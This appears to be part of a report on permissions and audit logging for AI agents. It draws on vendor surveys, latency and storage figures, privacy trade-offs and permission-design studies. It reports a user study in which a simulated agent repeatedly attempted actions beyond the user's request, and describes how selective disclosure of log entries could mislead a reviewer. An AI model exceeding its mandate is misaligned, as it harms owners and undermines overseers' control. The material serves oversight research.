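Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* describes an October 2026 survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. 84% said they had visibility into how AI systems access data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. The sponsor appears to be Illumio, whose vice president interprets the results in the article. Illumio sells software that restricts which systems can connect to each other, so it gains if companies worry about what their agents can reach.

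These answers are also self-reported, since nobody had to produce a log. Security managers have reason to overstate how much they can see, so an admission that they lack visibility is more believable than a claim that they have it. The 49% may include companies that can only read a log written by their own harness, so the share with records that would convince an outsider is probably much lower.

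A survey from another vendor, Cequence Security, which sells protection for agents, had similar results. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* reports that 46% of organizations couldn't easily produce a complete audit trail of one agent's past 30 days. In Cequence's press release for the survey, *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026), 94% of respondents were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% limited access that way. Only 34% checked an agent's authorization at the moment it acted.

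Claims of visibility into agents vary widely with the wording. Only 23% of more than 1,600 leaders surveyed by Rubrik, another security vendor, reported *full* visibility, and Rubrik thought even that was too high, according to ITWeb's *As agentic AI adoption accelerates, Rubrik warns of growing security gaps*. In Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments*, 68% had high confidence in their visibility, yet 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year. Token Security commissioned that survey of 418 professionals, according to The Paypers' *CSA survey finds that 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*. In the same survey, only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents, so many old credentials may still work.

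Records may also fail to show whether an agent or a person acted. More than two-thirds of organizations can't clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a person's, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human Actions* (2026). A better survey would pick one agent action from the previous month and ask each company to produce the authorization for it.

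### Delay and storage

Verifiable records add so little computing time that it is a poor reason to go without them. *AIP* (2026), a protocol for passing signed permissions between agents, added 2.35 milliseconds to a two-agent task that took about 2.75 seconds, or 0.086%. The language model accounted for nearly all the remaining time. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) describes a system that checks an agent's certificate and logs the call in 0.62 milliseconds, while a typical tool call takes 50 to 500 milliseconds.

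Some designs are slower. The prototype in *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (2026) took 58.6 milliseconds on average to verify a request, and about 14 more for each extra level of delegation. The slowest checks use a language model, as measurements in *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) show:

| Step | Time in milliseconds | Source |
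|---|---|---|
| Check an action against a policy and store the decision | 0.006–0.03 | *aiAuthZ* |
| Write a hash-chained log entry | 0.05 | *Agent Flight Recorder* |
| Create and check a signature | 0.2 | *Authenticated Workflows* |
| Record an action on the user's own computer | 0.7–1.3 | Zhang |
| Copy a model call to a separate ledger | 1.2 | Dai and colleagues |
| Look up permission in a cloud registry | 53 | Another system's figure, in *aiAuthZ* |
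| Have a language model review a prompt | 150–500 | *Authenticated Workflows* |

Most of these figures come from developers timing their own prototypes, so a busy company might see longer delays. But even ten times the delay would be hard to notice next to the time a model call takes, except in the last two rows.

Storage overhead is higher, though still small. An entry in *Agent Flight Recorder* takes 512 bytes, compared with 272 for a plain log entry. At 512 bytes per action, an agent system that took a million actions a day would fill about 94 gigabytes in six months. These entries hold only hashes and basic details, so the full prompts and files, which a reviewer may need, take additional space. In *Actions with Receipts* (2026), audit receipts increased storage by 16.9%.

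Keeping a second record outside the harness takes extra storage because it repeats much of the first. Dai and colleagues calculate that their ledger needs at least 1.08 times the space of the harness's own record. In practice it took 2.78 times as much, largely because two of the three harnesses rewrite their whole record at every step and the ledger saved every version.

The cost of outside checkpoints varies widely by network. *Agent Flight Recorder* projects that anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain but $2.30 on a network built on top of it. These projections assume fixed fees and currency prices, both of which change.

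### The work of defining permissions

People's time is probably the largest cost. In the October survey, most respondents agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat. But only about a quarter named defining an agent's permissions as one of their two main controls, the lowest share for any control. Illumio's Raghu Nandakumara explains that nobody wants to disrupt a useful agent, so companies plan to restrict it once they understand it better, but they rarely reach that point.

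Writing rules in advance may not save individuals much work either. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Some participants decided whether to approve each action, and others relied on a model's review. The rest chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information.

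The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but they did not reliably save time once Yan included setup. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. The rules also gave less protection. The agent carried out 148 of its 245 attempts to exceed the request, 133 of them with participants' approval when asked. The share of attempts blocked was 20 percentage points lower than with individual approval.

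The categories were very broad, so narrower rules might have worked better, but they would also have taken longer to write. Deriving permissions from each task, as in the systems that Zhou and Zhang survey, could save some of that work. Current products offer few options between broad categories and narrow rules. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found large gaps in usability, transparency and user control.

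Supervision takes time as well. More than 80% of respondents to Rubrik's survey said manually overseeing agents took more work than the agents saved. Rubrik has an interest in that answer, but it is plausible for companies still learning to use agents.

### Privacy

A log that can show who permitted an action also shows what people were doing. The invoice agent's full log would reveal which companies the owner deals with and when she works. In a firm, a manager could use the record of approvals to monitor how quickly each employee answers prompts. The log may also contain the names and messages of people who never agreed to deal with an agent.

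Privacy already limits monitoring. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a survey of 600 security chiefs by the security company Trellix. In it, 46% cited privacy, legal and compliance limits as a barrier to detecting insider incidents, more than cited any other barrier.

The simplest remedy is to delete logs early. This protects everyone in them, but a reviewer can't investigate a dispute that begins after they're gone. A company could instead keep the details for a few weeks and the hashes for years. A party that had saved its own copy of an entry could then still prove it was genuine, but nobody could recover a lost entry from its hash.

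Kasselman and colleagues recommend opaque tokens, which only the authorization server can interpret, when a service should learn as little as possible about the owner. A stolen log then reveals less, but a reviewer also needs the authorization server's records. The tokens protect the owner's privacy only from the service, since the authorization server may learn every time and place the owner's agent uses them.

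Selective disclosure lets a reviewer read only the relevant entries. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts each entry with its own key, which the software calculates from a key for the whole batch. If a dispute concerns three entries out of a thousand, the operator hands over three keys. The reviewer decrypts those entries, hashes them and checks the hashes against the outside checkpoint, but cannot read the other 997.

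The operator could use this to mislead the reviewer by revealing the question "Delete 212 files?" and the deletion but withholding the owner's "no" in between. Both disclosed entries would pass every check. The reviewer should therefore ask for a continuous stretch of the log, although this sacrifices some privacy. The protection also depends on cooperation, because anyone who obtains the batch key, for instance through a court order, can read the entire batch.

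Credentials can hide details in a similar way. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* tests a method for revealing six of a certificate's 16 fields while proving that the issuer signed all 16. Creating the proof takes about 15 milliseconds and checking it takes about 14. Both are over 140 times slower than a basic check, but fast enough for most uses. A service could confirm the scope without learning the owner's name. A reviewer would have to check that none of the hidden fields limited that scope.

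People in the EU have a right to have their personal data erased in some circumstances, which is harder to do when the log is append-only. Zhang suggests encrypting each person's entries with a separate key and destroying the key on request. The hashes would still match, so a reviewer could confirm that the entries existed but not read them. Zhang hasn't built this feature, and it would need a rule against destroying keys once a dispute has begun.

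### Who might be shut out

If every agent had to carry a credential tied to an identified owner, people might no longer be able to use agents anonymously, even for reasonable purposes such as researching a disease or a debt adviser. Small developers would have to support the required standards and persuade services to trust them. To save effort, services might accept logins only from a few large companies, any of which could then disable a person's agents by suspending her account. Identification also makes it easier for websites to refuse agents, as Amazon wants to do.

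The people writing the standards mostly work for larger companies. Kasselman and colleagues work for companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI, Okta and Ping Identity, the last two of which specialize in identity services. That doesn't make their recommendations wrong. Anyone can comment on an IETF draft, but a small developer is less likely to have staff with time to do so.

One reply is that a credential doesn't have to reveal the owner's name to the service, though the login provider may still know who the owner is. Another is that credentials don't have to come from a large provider. *AIP* lets an agent create its own key and use it without registering anywhere. A reviewer can then tell that the same key signed two requests, but not who controlled it. The key is also the agent's whole identity, so if someone steals it, the agent has to start again with a new key.

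Kasselman and colleagues' draft also lets a developer publish an agent's details at a web address or register the agent automatically. Automatic registration is common among MCP servers because there are too many kinds of agent to register by hand. Zhou and colleagues found the most flaws in this process, affecting 96.6% of the servers they tested. Software can in principle combine open access with reliable identification, but current software often does this badly.

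The case against credentials is strongest when a rule would cover everything an agent does, because an agent has little need for a credential to read a public web page. It does need one to empty a bank account, and the account's owner has already identified herself to the bank.

### Which actions justify the expense

In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 53% of companies let agents handle low-risk tasks alone and had people review riskier ones, but only 11% automatically blocked actions that exceeded an agent's scope. In a 2026 poll by ISACA, a professional association, 36% of respondents said people approved most AI actions before they happened.

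Basic log entries are cheap enough to keep for almost every action. Human approval, detailed content and long retention are worth adding when an action is hard to undo, costs a lot or affects other people. The invoice agent could list files without approval, but it should get approval through the authorization server before deleting them permanently. If the drive kept deleted files in a trash folder for 30 days, a log entry would probably be enough.

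The right kind of record also depends on who might dispute it. *Agent Flight Recorder* accepts hash chains and write-once storage as sufficient for a company's internal audits. Two companies that have agreed on an auditor may do better with a timestamping service, which is cheaper and simpler than a blockchain. A public blockchain makes more sense when the parties haven't agreed on anyone neutral to trust.

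Nandakumara advises companies to start with the agent that can reach data they can't risk losing, write down the three or four things it needs to do, and limit it to those. This would take far less work than writing a policy for every agent and would cover the actions most likely to cause a serious dispute.

A declaration is enough when a mistake would do little harm or the owner can easily check the result. If an agent says it has put its owner's holiday photos in date order, she can look at them. She doesn't need a signed grant to show that she asked for a restaurant suggestion. But if the agent books a table and the restaurant charges $200 for a missed reservation, she will want a record of what she approved.
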